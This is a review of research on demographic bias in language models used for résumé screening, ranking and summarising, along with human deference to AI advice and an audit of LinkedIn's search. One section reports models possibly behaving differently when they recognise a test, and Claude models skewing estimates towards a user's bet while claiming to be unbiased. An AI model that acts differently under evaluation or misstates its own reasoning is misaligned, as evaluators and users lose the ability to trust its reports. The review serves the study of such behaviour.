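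Adding detail sometimes reduced bias. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning removed the gap, and asking for selectivity brought it back. A researcher who tested each change separately could not have predicted their combined effect, so adding one or two details may not be enough to make a simple test realistic.

Meta's careers page contains phrases about people from all backgrounds, and these might have led the models to favour some candidates. Karvonen and Marks removed these phrases, and the gaps stayed about the same. The pattern also appeared with General Motors, and with the defence software company Palantir for a job in Texas.

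Part of the change may be a ceiling effect, like the one that could have hidden bias in GPT-4's yes/no answers. The open-weight models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants in the simple setting, which left little room for a gap, and 40% to 83% in the realistic setting. Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40%, while its gap grew from 2 points to 11. By a rough calculation, the odds ratio behind the 11-point gap would produce a gap of about 5 points at an 87% acceptance rate. That is more than the 2 points observed, so the ceiling could explain much of the increase but probably not all of it.

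The result is still just as important to an employer. A company that interviews only a few applicants will never use a model at a 90% acceptance rate, and an 11-point gap affects real people whatever its statistical cause. The statistical explanation does suggest an easy way to improve simple tests, which is to set the acceptance rate close to the employer's before concluding that a model is fair.

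The models' written reasoning didn't help to detect the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it by keyword and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They also looked closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal. In one example, the explanations for the two decisions each look reasonable when read alone. The model's response described Tamika Williams's government and military experience as transferable and recommended an interview. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mainly governmental and military.

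The researchers also replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. The researchers chose colleges of similar standing in the same cities, but a college can still signal prestige or academic focus as well as race.

To check this, they changed the models' internal calculations. A model represents text as long lists of numbers called *activations*. Karvonen and Marks took the invented decisions from the 70-decision test and compared the average activations for Black and white people, and for men and women. The difference between two averages gives a direction $u$, and the midpoint between the groups along that direction is $b$. While the model reads an application, the method moves each activation $v$ to the midpoint:

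$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

After this change, the groups no longer differ along that direction in the model. The remaining gaps in the open-weight models were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The method also shrank the gap between colleges, even though the directions came from different material. This suggests the models were probably responding at least partly to race. The method lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

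The invented decisions were useful for repairing the models even though simple prompts hadn't revealed the bias. This is a good reason for researchers to keep using simple material, but it gives little support for using that material to certify a model.

The realistic prompts still differ considerably from actual recruitment. They mostly lack a detailed job description, cover one field and compare only Black with white and male with female applicants. Even with the added context, the model judges one applicant at a time and answers yes or no. Karvonen and Marks show that a near-zero result on one yes/no prompt doesn't carry over to another. How the same details would change a ranking or a summary is still unknown.

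### Twenty-nine models and 177 occupations

A bias found in information technology jobs might not appear in other occupations. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, covered 177 occupations that account for nearly half of US employment. They generated candidate profiles from public data on the skills, education and experience each job requires, then turned the profiles into résumés. A block of text on each résumé stated the person's gender and race, and whether they reported a disability.

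Each model compared 70,800 pairs of candidates, with a description of the role, and answered "1" or "2" to choose one. The candidates in a pair differed in qualifications as well as demographics, so the researchers separated the effects with a regression that predicts the log odds of choosing the first candidate from the differences between the two. They can then compare the demographic effects with the effect of an extra year of education.

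The table converts the average effects for the 20 models that developers had trained to follow instructions into choices between two otherwise identical candidates. The last column comes from earlier correspondence experiments with human employers:

| Candidate | Chosen out of 100 pairs | Responses from human employers |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, against a man | 53 | 4% more |
| Black, against white | 52 | 32% fewer |
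| Disabled, against non-disabled | 48 | 41% fewer |

In relative terms, the models chose women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. Being a woman helped a candidate about as much as an extra year of education. All 20 models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, but some models favoured disabled candidates while others favoured non-disabled ones.

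The comparison with human employers is approximate. Employers in those experiments responded to separate applications and could invite several people or nobody, whereas the models had to choose one of two applicants. The models also read an explicit demographic label, the cue they recognise most reliably. US employers normally withhold this information from the people who screen applications, so the effects might be smaller with ordinary résumés.

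Morehouse and colleagues had predicted that bias would be weaker for the more prominent categories, but gender had a larger effect than disability. Of race, gender and disability, only disability showed the historically disadvantaged group faring worse, so a test limited to race and gender would have missed this.

### What alignment training changed

Wang, Shen and Thaler also compared ten models with their *pre-trained* versions to find out where these effects come from. A pre-trained model has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and behave as people want, which the researchers call alignment. Alignment increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

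These percentages are large partly because the starting effects were so small. The pre-trained models also gave almost no weight to qualifications, so they were barely doing the task. Alignment also increased the weight of every qualification, by 235% to 352%. Relative to qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by somewhere between 10% and 50%, and the disability penalty shrank.

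Alignment might be better described as making the models able to choose between candidates, with demographics then influencing the choice along with everything else. The distinction hardly matters to an applicant, because nobody would screen résumés with a pre-trained model, but it does matter for explaining the effect. The comparison covers all the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from material about discrimination.

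After alignment, the models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit than other candidates for the same general skills. They also penalised these groups more when a résumé showed no work experience. Of the three groups, disabled candidates got the smallest extra credit and the largest extra penalty.

The researchers then examined the safety portion of the training data for Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample whose training data is fully open. Disability came up in 4.6% of the examples, compared with 5.1% for race and 5.8% for gender. The differences were larger among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability came up 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. Alignment also shifted the effect of a disability label towards rejection in the model's later layers, while it shifted the effects of race and gender labels towards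 selection.

This fits Tamkin and colleagues' suggestion that anti-bias training can overshoot, but it may overshoot only for groups that are discussed enough in the training data. The evidence is weak so far because it compares only three groups, using data from one model family. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same data, add more examples about disability to one, and see whether the disability penalty disappears in that copy.

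### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

Recent models' reasoning often mentions that the prompt might be a test. A bare yes/no question that states an invented applicant's race and gender and warns against discrimination is easy to recognize as one. If models treat applicants more equally when a prompt looks like a test, even a reliable bias score could understate their bias in ordinary use.

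Models seem able to tell evaluation from normal use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six open-weight models, from the Qwen, Olmo, Gemma and Nemotron families, all had internal activations that distinguished the two. This shows that the information is available to a model, but not that it affects decisions about people.

Counting how often models mention that they suspect a test won't settle whether the suspicion affects their decisions, because their written reasoning can misdescribe what shapes an answer. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Claude models often adjusted their estimates until they landed on that side, while repeatedly saying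 that they meant to give an unbiased answer. A suspicion of being tested could in principle also affect a hiring decision without the model acknowledging it.

The closest evidence on gender bias is about prompt wording. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, studied which pronouns six open-weight models linked with physical attributes such as baldness or long hair. Some prompts read like ordinary text, and others contained an instruction, mentioned gender or did both. For example, a prompt might begin "The word that immediately comes to mind" or ask for a "gendered pronoun".

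In most of the models tested, changing the wording moved about half of the probability from one pronoun to another. Prompts that looked more like a bias test produced more "they" and less "he". Small changes to prompts from earlier studies often shifted or reversed the pattern of bias.

This could be test behaviour, but it need not depend on the model detecting a test. Asking for a gendered pronoun is different from asking for any word, and texts that discuss gender probably use "they" more often. Gao and Kreiss say they aren't claiming that models have a separate internal state for tests.

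The results of Karvonen and Marks can be explained in the same two ways. The models may have recognised the short prompt as a bias test and taken the Meta prompt for real work. Or the company details and lower acceptance rates may have changed the decisions without the models suspecting a test. Every version contained an anti-bias instruction, so the models had a strong hint of what the researchers cared about even in the realistic prompts.

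None of these experiments shows that recognising a test changes demographic bias in hiring decisions. A researcher could check this by giving a model the same résumés with a sentence saying that this is a test, a sentence saying that a recruiter will act on the answer, or a neutral sentence of the same length. If the gap between groups shrank only when the prompt announced a test, recognition would be the likely cause. The researcher would also need to compare acceptance rates, because a model might accept more people when the prompt announces a test, and that alone could narrow the gap.

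## What do tests modelled on recruiters' work find?

Even the more realistic prompts of Karvonen and Marks asked only for a yes or no. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models rank résumés against a job advertisement and summarise the best ones, the two jobs that the recruiter with 200 résumés wants done. This paper is the December 2025 version of the preprint in which Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant criticised accept/reject and salary tests. Both versions report the same ranking results, but the later one covers six summarising models instead of three.

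### The workflow and the résumés

Seshadri and colleagues interviewed several companies that use language models in hiring, but non-disclosure agreements prevent the researchers from giving details. They assumed a workflow in which software ranks all the résumés and keeps the top few, then a language model writes a paragraph about each one. They tested the two stages separately.

The ranking stage uses an *embedding model* rather than a chatbot. The model turns a whole document into a list of numbers, much as older software did for single words. The ranking software then sorts the résumés by how similar their numbers are to the advertisement's. Most embedding models can't write, so they can't answer yes/no questions.

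The researchers collected real résumés through LinkedIn, Slack and X, mostly from people in technology and academia. To protect privacy, they used these only as examples for Cohere's language model Command-R, which wrote 525 synthetic résumés for 22 professions. They also took 1,175 résumés from Kaggle, a public data site, in fields that include construction and fitness. They chose 154 job advertisements from LinkedIn.

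The researchers started with résumés without names and made four versions of each, using the surname Williams and first names typical of Black women, white women, Black men or white men. For the synthetic résumés, they also had Command-R add awards, clubs and volunteering to suit each group. In one example, Latoya Williams volunteers at Black Girls Code and belongs to a Black students' association, while Heather Williams volunteers at Girls Who Code and co-founded a club for women in technology. Such details make the test more realistic, because real résumés contain them. But if Heather ranks higher, the reason could be that she co-founded a club rather than that her name is typical of white women.

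### Differences between summaries

The models wrote a summary of 100 or 200 words about each applicant and their suitability for the job. Software then scored the summaries on five properties:

- reading ease, based on the length of sentences and words
- reading time, based on the number of characters
- polarity, or how positive the wording is
- subjectivity, or how much opinion the text contains
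- regard, or how favourably the text portrays the person

Seshadri and colleagues used paired t-tests to compare average scores between groups, such as Black and white men. With every combination of property, prompt setting and pair of groups, each model got 80 tests for race and 80 for gender. The researchers report the share of tests that found a significant difference:

| | January preprint | December version |
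|---|---|---|
| Summarising models | 3 | 6 |
| Correction for running many tests | Bonferroni (strict) | Benjamini–Hochberg (less strict) |
| Tests that found a difference by race | about 10% on average | up to 20% |
| Tests that found a difference by gender | about 1% on average | up to 3% |

In the December version, Mixtral 8x7B had the most differences by race, at 16.76% on average. Only Command-R had none, but it had also generated the synthetic résumés, which might have made its summaries of them more consistent. However, the researchers found similar trends with the Kaggle résumés.

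These figures are percentages of tests, although the preprint's abstract describes differences in about 10% of summaries, and the December version describes a worst case in which models portray 20% of the remaining candidates less favourably. A significant test means that hundreds of summaries differ on average in one property. It doesn't show how many applicants got a worse summary, and the percentages don't show which group fared better. With 525 pairs of summaries, a gap of little more than a tenth of a standard deviation can be significant.

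The five properties also don't directly measure how strongly the summary recommends the applicant, even though the prompt is about the applicant's suitability and a recruiter would probably look for this. A model could call white men "an excellent fit" and Black men "a good fit" in prose that is equally readable and almost equally positive.

### What the HR staff checked

To find out whether the automated measures matter to people who hire, Seshadri and colleagues recruited six HR professionals from the US, Canada and the UK. They showed them pairs of summaries of the same candidate, 200 pairs in total, and asked which they preferred. The summaries in a pair differed in one deliberate way:

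| Difference between the summaries | What the six HR professionals preferred |
|---|---|
| Figures for the candidate's achievements, or none | Four preferred figures and one preferred none |
| Work experience only, or the whole résumé | Four modestly preferred the narrow focus and two were neutral |
| The candidate's own impact, or the team's | Three slightly preferred the candidate's own impact and one strongly preferred the team's |

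In each row, the two kinds of summary also differed significantly on all five automated measures. The researchers conclude that the measures are good proxies for human preferences.

The check supports a weaker claim, that the measures can pick up differences that some HR staff care about. The staff never compared a summary written for Latoya with one written for Heather, and the deliberate differences were probably much larger than those a name produces. Nobody checked whether the measures stay the same when HR staff see no difference, so a significant result could reflect something the staff wouldn't notice. The staff also disagreed with one another. Seshadri and colleagues say this doesn't matter because they test only for differences, in either direction. That's a fair defence of the test, but it also means an employer can't use the measures to find out whom the summaries would hurt.

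### Who reaches the top of the ranking

For the ranking task, Seshadri and colleagues used two measures to test four embedding models, two from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral.

*Non-uniformity* measures how often groups are unevenly represented at the top of the ranking. The researchers pooled all four versions of every résumé, took the top 5% or 10% for each advertisement, and used a chi-squared test to check whether each group supplied about a quarter of them. The split was significantly uneven for an average of 3.66% of advertisements, and chance could produce about that many at the usual 5% threshold. But the test assumes that the résumés are independent, and four versions of one résumé tend to get similar rankings, so it can miss real differences.

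When the researchers combined the seven advertisements for each occupation, the figure rose to 30.68%. They attribute this to the larger sample, not to a greater imbalance. They also used the same résumés for all seven advertisements, so a name the model happens to rank highly can count seven times.

Counting how often each group is the largest in the top 10% is simpler and gives better evidence of bias. Without bias, each group should be the largest for roughly a quarter of the advertisements. With Mistral's model, white men were the largest group for 72.73% of them and white women for 5.19%. With Cohere's model, white women were the largest group for 48.05% and Black men for 3.90%. Few of the differences for individual advertisements were significant, so the leads were probably small, but with each model they tended to go to the same group. An employer who switched from one model to the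 other would change which applicants benefit.

*Exclusion* is the share of top-ranked résumés that drop out after a change, such as a new name:

$$\text{exclusion}_n = \frac{\text{top-}n\text{ résumés that rank below }n\text{ after the change}}{n}$$

When the researchers changed the race or gender that the name suggested, an average of 45.75% of the résumés in the top five dropped out of it. Even with a shortlist of 100, more than 12% dropped out for every model.

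### Typos, line breaks and other names

Losing nearly half the shortlist looks like severe discrimination. But Seshadri and colleagues also made changes that had nothing to do with race or gender. They swapped one name for another from the same group, matched for how common it is. They changed ten random characters to imitate typing errors, and they replaced line breaks with spaces. These are the average exclusion rates over all models and shortlist sizes:

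| Change to the résumé | Synthetic résumés | Kaggle résumés |
|---|---|---|
| Name suggests another gender | 31.78% | 25.47% |
| Name suggests another race | 31.66% | 25.40% |
| Spaces instead of line breaks | 27.98% | 15.35% |

Replacing a name with another from the same group displaced about as many résumés as replacing it with one from a different group. Typing errors generally displaced fewer résumés than changes in spacing did. For Mistral's model, changing only the spacing removed 72.76% of the top five résumés.

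Rankings this crowded are unstable at the top. Five résumés out of 525 are about the top 1%, and some of them got there partly because their names happened to raise their scores, an advantage that a new name removes. If the name accounted for a tenth of the variation in scores, and the scores followed a normal distribution, a random new name would push about 46% of the top 1% off the shortlist. That is almost exactly the observed 45.75%, even though the calculation assumes no group bias. The observed figure therefore provides very little information about discrimination, although it should worry an employer who thinks the top five are the five best applicants.

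Comparing the two directions of a change is more informative, because random instability should affect both equally. With Mistral's model, changing men's names to women's removed 63.28% of the top five synthetic résumés, while changing women's names to men's removed 27.93%. Instability can't easily explain a gap of 35 points. The other three models showed the opposite pattern for gender. They also dropped more résumés when a white name became a Black one than the reverse, so they seem to favour women's names and white names.

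Adding the awards and clubs made rankings change more, especially for race. Exclusion rose by 16.41 points when a white applicant became Black and by 2.90 points in the other direction. The difference might be a response to race, or the white versions might contain more words that match the job advertisements. The two versions of the paper report identical figures but differ on how the awards and clubs were added. In the preprint's prompt, Command-R rewrote the whole résumé, while in the December version it wrote only the new sections. If the figures come from fully rewritten résumés, other wording may have changed too, which was the problem that Christian and Mazor found in Discrim-Eval.

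### An earlier study of résumé search

The non-uniformity measure comes from Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They ranked 554 public résumés against 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, using 120 first names, each paired with the surname Williams. The three embedding models they used are all further-trained versions of Mistral 7B, a small language model.

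White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests, and women's names in only 11.1%. Black men's names did worst, losing to other groups in up to 100% of comparisons. Most of the gender difference came from a gap between Black men's and Black women's names, while white men's and white women's names had similar selection rates.

These results look far more one-sided than those of Seshadri and colleagues, who found that different models favoured different groups. This may be partly because Wilson and Caliskan tested three closely related models. They also made more than three million comparisons, so even a small bias could be statistically significant. The 85.1% therefore shows how consistently white names had an advantage, but not how large the advantage was. Impact ratios that Wilson, Kang and colleagues later calculated for GritLM, one of the three models, suggest a substantial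 gap between white and Black men.

Wilson and Caliskan also found that the result depends on how common the names are in the models' training text. Distinctively Black names tend to be rarer than white ones. Whether white or Black names had the advantage in most tests depended on how the researchers matched the names for frequency. Matching the frequencies exactly is the right way to find out whether a model responds to race itself. But real applicants' names aren't matched, and a model that favors common names would harm Black applicants whatever the reason. To predict harm, researchers should therefore use names that are as common or rare as those of real applicants.

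Wilson and Caliskan also found that the number of biased outcomes rose by 22.2% when they shortened the résumés, so that the name made up more of the text. A model may therefore show more bias on a prompt that contains little more than a name than on a full résumé.

### Weighting bias by its harm

Even a perfect hiring test would cover only one use. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, combined 12 tests from nine areas into one score, and gave more weight to areas where bias does more damage. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health have a weight of 3. Education, recommendations and translation have a weight of 2, and news summaries and general chatbots have a weight of 1. If $s_d$ is a model's fairness score on test $d$, from 0 to 1, and $w_d$ is the weight, the overall score is:

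$$\text{HALF} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_d w_d\, s_d}{\sum_d w_d}$$

The paper describes HALF as aligned with deployment, but its recruitment test is a simplified one. The model reads a real job description and a real anonymised résumé from a Ukrainian technology jobs site, and must reply "Admit" or "Reject" without giving reasons. The researchers added phrases such as "Arab female software engineer" and counted how often the verdict changed from the one for a neutral résumé:

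| Model | Verdicts that changed | Plain average of the 12 scores | Score weighted by harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.1% | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| o4-mini | 9.4% | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.2% | 56.6 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17.5% | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7% | 48.6 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3B | 30.5% | 45.8 | 44.2 |
| Llama 1B | 37.0% | 42.5 | 43.3 |
| Llama 8B | 19.3% | 42.7 | 41.6 |

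Mekky and colleagues don't report how often a verdict changes when someone adds a neutral phrase or asks again. The flips, like the displaced résumés, may therefore reflect instability instead of bias, particularly in the small Llama models.

The paper's own scores don't support its main claim that weighting by harm changes the ranking of the models considerably. The unweighted totals it reports, such as 76.3 for Claude, don't match the plain averages of its 12 columns, which the table shows. With the correct averages, weighting swaps o4-mini with GPT-4.1 mini and swaps two Llama models that are almost tied. Weighting by harm is still a reasonable idea, and it could matter more with other models or weights.

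HALF scores are also relative, because the researchers standardise each test result against the eight models' average. If every model became half as biased, the scores wouldn't change. An employer can use the scores to compare these eight models but can't tell from a score of 60 whether a model is safe to use.

The individual scores allow a rough comparison between yes/no verdicts and summaries from the same models. In one HALF test, models summarise news articles about a man or a woman, and the summaries are checked for gendered wording and for missing or invented people. Across the eight models, the hiring score and the summary score correlate at about −0.71 (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.02). The models with the most stable hiring verdicts tended to write the more biased summaries, so those verdicts would have been a poor guide to choosing a model for writing summaries. Eight models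 are too few to trust this figure, and news articles aren't résumés.

### Do models pick the better candidate?

A model that chose candidates at random would pass a test for equal selection rates, but it would be no use to an employer. Castleman and colleagues, whose pairs of equally qualified candidates showed how ties can hide a preference, therefore also tested whether models recognise the better of two candidates.

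They took real job advertisements and had a language model list the required and preferred qualifications. For each job, a model wrote a résumé that met exactly the requirements. It then made a stronger version by adding one to three preferred qualifications, or a weaker one by removing one to three required ones. The models under test could choose a candidate or decline to choose. These are the shares of pairs in which they picked the better one, with ranges where the result depended on which model had written the résumés:

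| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart | Real résumés, one to three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 43% |

The last column uses anonymised résumés that software engineers had posted on Reddit. Models scored 9 points lower on these, on average, than on synthetic résumés for software jobs, though the models' ranking stayed much the same. Synthetic résumés therefore seem to overstate how well models would do in practice.

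Most errors were refusals to choose, and the typical model chose the worse candidate in only 7% of its errors. Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest score in most columns because it declined so often, whereas Llama 3.1 8B chose the worse candidate in 65% of its errors. An employer who sends undecided cases to a human would lose little by using the larger Llama model, but these figures don't show how accurate the model would be if it had to choose every time.

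Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at spotting the stronger candidate, but it was less even-handed than GPT-5 when forced to choose between equally qualified candidates. When candidates differed in qualifications, the models made errors at similar rates for every race and gender. Demographics mattered mainly when neither candidate was clearly better qualified. Such close calls are probably common near the cutoff when 200 people apply for one job.

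None of the ranking studies has tested embedding models this way. Wilson and Caliskan found that résumés were more similar to job descriptions from their own occupation than to those from other occupations, by 0.0437 on the cosine scale. This shows that the models can distinguish between occupations, but not whether they can identify the better candidate within one, which is what a recruiter needs to know.

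### How close are these tests to hiring?

The ranking and summary tests are closer to the recruiter's work than a yes/no question is, but they fit some employers better than others. The results for embedding models apply to a company whose software searches a database of applicants, but not to the recruiter if he pastes his 200 résumés into a chatbot and asks for a ranking. Seshadri and colleagues had models summarise résumés without first selecting the best ones, so they didn't observe what happens when a biased ranking feeds into a biased summary.

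The applicant pools are also artificial. Real applicants for a job probably vary more in quality than 525 résumés written by a single model, and a clearly outstanding applicant should be harder to push out of the top five. The messier Kaggle résumés did move less in the rankings. No study here includes a recruiter who decides whom to interview, so all the results describe only what models produce.

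### Do the conclusions differ from those of yes/no tests?

The tests' results differ most on race. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) had 14 chatbot models act as HR screeners on more than 24,000 paired applications each. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. Most other recent decision tests had similar results. But the embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested, which also date from around 2024, mostly favoured white names, as did three of the four that Seshadri and colleagues tested.

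The type of model may explain this better than the type of task. Embedding models are trained to match documents and may not have had the anti-bias training that may make chatbots overcorrect. If so, a company could test its chatbot with yes/no questions, find a slight preference for Black applicants, and not realise that its search software has already ranked them lower.

Decision tests usually find a preference for women or no gender gap, while the summaries in Seshadri and colleagues' study hardly differed between men and women. The models might describe men and women alike, or the study's five measures might miss the differences that affect a decision. Researchers have given GPT-4o both kinds of test, but with different résumés, names and prompts, and the summary results don't show which gender the model favoured, so they can't be compared with the decision tests on that point.

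The results match most closely for Claude Sonnet 4, which favoured Black applicants in the yes/no decisions about jobs at Meta. It was also among the least even-handed models when Castleman and colleagues made models choose between two candidates, a test in which Black and female software engineers generally did better. This suggests that a model's yes/no answers may agree with its choices between two candidates, although both are short answers.

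None of these studies compared yes/no answers with rankings and summaries from the same models, using the same résumés and names. Seshadri and colleagues could easily have added a yes/no question to their summary experiment. For rankings, GritLM would be a good first model to test because its developers trained it both to compare documents and to write text. A researcher could ask it whether each applicant should get an interview, rank the same applicants by their embeddings, and see whether the two methods favour the same people.

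## Do realistic tests predict what happens to people?

When a model ranks an applicant 40th out of 200, the ranking harms her only if the recruiter phones people near the top and leaves her out, and the employer then gives someone else a job she had some chance of getting. A bias can grow, shrink or vanish at either step, so even a test that faithfully copies the ranking task is only a proxy for what happens to her.

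Nobody appears to have measured how well realistic tests predict outcomes by comparing many models' bias scores with interviews or hires at the employers that use them. But there is some evidence about each separate step between scores and outcomes, and older research covers much the same question for human employers.

### What employers say and what they do

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented résumés. Employers responded to 9.7% of the résumés with white-sounding names and 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names, a difference of about 50%. Correspondence experiments on language models copy this design, but the employers in the 2004 study believed they were filling real jobs. Even that study could measure only callbacks, not job offers,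 because the invented applicants couldn't attend interviews.

In *Walking the Talk?* (2005), Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian compared what employers said they would do with what they did. In an experiment in Milwaukee, young Black and white men applied in person for entry-level jobs, some of them presenting a criminal record for a drug offence. Employers called back 17% of the white men with a record and 5% of the Black men with one. Months later, interviewers phoned the same employers, described an applicant much like the one who had come in, and asked how likely they would be to hire him. About 62% said they were likely to, whether the man described was white or Black.

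The low callback rates don't by themselves prove that the employers misreported their views. An employer can be willing to hire a man with a record and still prefer another applicant, just as a model can say yes to everyone and still rank some people last. The other two results are more damaging to the survey. It showed no racial gap where the experiment showed a large one, and employers who said they were likely to hire such a man were no more likely to have called one back. (With 199 employers and few callbacks, a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed.)

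Survey answers can also predict behaviour well. Some Swiss municipalities used to decide citizenship applications by secret ballot, after sending voters a leaflet that described each applicant. In *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior* (2015), Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto asked survey respondents to judge fictional applicants described by the same kinds of traits, such as country of origin and years in Switzerland. The effects of these traits on the survey answers closely matched their effects on the real votes. The match was best when respondents saw two applicants side by side.

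A likely reason for the difference is that the Swiss survey copied a simple decision, a private judgement on a short written profile. The phone question in Milwaukee left out the other applicants, the meeting in person and the consequences of a bad hire. If language models behave similarly, a yes/no question should be a better proxy for software that accepts or rejects people one at a time than for a recruiter choosing among 200 résumés. But this is an analogy with people and needs to be tested on models.

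### People who see a model's advice

Employers often answer concerns about biased models by saying that a human makes the final decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how well this protects against bias. They recruited people in the United States through an online research platform and analysed 1,526 résumé-screening decisions by 528 of them.

In each decision, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. All the candidates had men's names. Two were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers threw out any decision that included him. In the remaining decisions, participants chose either both white candidates and one of the others, or one white candidate and both of the others. The 16 occupations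 were either well paid, such as nurse practitioner, or badly paid, such as housekeeper.

Participants first chose without advice. They then made three more decisions with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had simulated. Some recommendations were neutral, and some always favoured one group. The "moderate" ones favoured white candidates about as often as three real embedding models did when the researchers had them rank résumés, or favoured the other group equally often. The table shows how often the advice favoured white candidates and how often participants then chose two of them:

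| Advice | Well-paid jobs: advice | Well-paid jobs: choices | Badly paid jobs: advice | Badly paid jobs: choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Always favours white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Always favours the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

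The choices followed the advice closely in both directions. A simple model gives a rough idea of how closely. Suppose participants copy the advice a share $f$ of the time and otherwise choose as they did without it. If $a$ is how often the advice favours white candidates and $b$ is how often participants did so unaided, the result is:

$$\text{choices favouring white candidates} = f a + (1 - f)\,b$$

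For well-paid jobs, participants copied one-sided advice an estimated 81% of the time ($f$ = 0.81), whichever candidates the advice favoured. For badly paid jobs, $f$ was 0.74 when the advice favoured white candidates and 0.67 when it favoured the other candidates.

The effect on candidates is smaller than the 90% figure suggests, because the design guaranteed each group at least one place. When 90% of participants pick two white candidates, white candidates are selected 95% of the time and the others 55%, for an impact ratio of 0.58. With the moderate advice, which is closer to what real models produce, the ratio is 0.71. Both ratios are well below the usual warning level of 0.8. Without advice, participants had shown no significant preference.

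Even participants who called the recommendations poor became 44.6% less likely to prefer white candidates for well-paid jobs when the advice always favoured the other group. Wilson and colleagues also found that participants who had just taken a test of their unconscious associations between race and status chose about 13% more candidates who went against the stereotype. That result is less certain because none of the direct comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

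Participants in the experiment probably deferred to the advice more than recruiters would, at least in some ways. The candidates were equally good, so following the advice never meant choosing a weaker one, and participants had no stake in who got the job. A real model also makes mistakes about qualifications, which an experienced recruiter may notice and learn from. On the other hand, participants had four minutes for five résumés, and a recruiter with 200 to read has less time for each.

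### How a reviewer can pass on, amplify or cancel a bias

Participants in that experiment mostly passed the bias on, but Wilson and colleagues describe earlier research as inconsistent on whether people amplify or reduce a model's bias. In one earlier experiment with German and Turkish candidates, people relied less on the recommendations when they noticed the bias.

Suppose a model recommends either a man or a woman from each pair of equally qualified candidates. The table shows how often three invented recruiters would end up choosing the man:

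| Recruiter | Model recommends the man 60% of the time | Model recommends the man 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Has no preference and copies the model 80% of the time | 58% | 50% |
| Chooses women 60% of the time alone and copies the model half the time | 50% | 45% |
| Accepts 90% of recommendations for men and 60% of those for women | 70% | 65% |

The first recruiter passes on nearly all of the model's bias. The second cancels it, but only because her own preference happens to run the other way. The third amplifies it by trusting the model more when it recommends a man, and he chooses men 65% of the time even when the model is unbiased. A ranking test would correctly find no bias in that model, but it would mispredict what happens to women at his company.

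The same model can harm applicants at one employer and not at another. This limits how well any test of the model alone could predict who gets interviews, however realistic the résumés.

### Systems that employers already use

Audits of deployed systems can study real people instead of invented applicants. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, AAAI 2026) examined the search engine that recruiters use to find candidates on LinkedIn. The engine is a ranking system rather than a chatbot, but it does the first part of a recruiter's job.

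The researchers did this without LinkedIn's permission, using a cheaper version of its recruiting product. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran 78 searches from New York and collected about 26,000 candidates. They inferred gender mostly from first names. For some searches they could see all the results, so they could compare women's share of the top places with their share of the full list.

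In nearly every such search, women were underrepresented in the first 25 results. The gap narrowed lower in the rankings and had nearly disappeared by about rank 75 to 100. It would hardly affect a recruiter who reads four pages of results, but many don't read that far.

LinkedIn reported in 2019 that it reorders results so that each gender's share at every point in the list matches its share of all the results. Its measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the worse-off group's actual share to its expected share. LinkedIn's average for the top 100 was −0.259 before the correction and −0.011 after it. If women made up 40% of the results, they would make up 30.9% of the top 100 at −0.259 and 39.6% at −0.011. Behzad and colleagues found values significantly worse than −0.011 at each of the first four pages, and women were consistently the worse-off group.

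When the researchers repeated a search on later days, women were also about 7 percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the top 25 and top 50.

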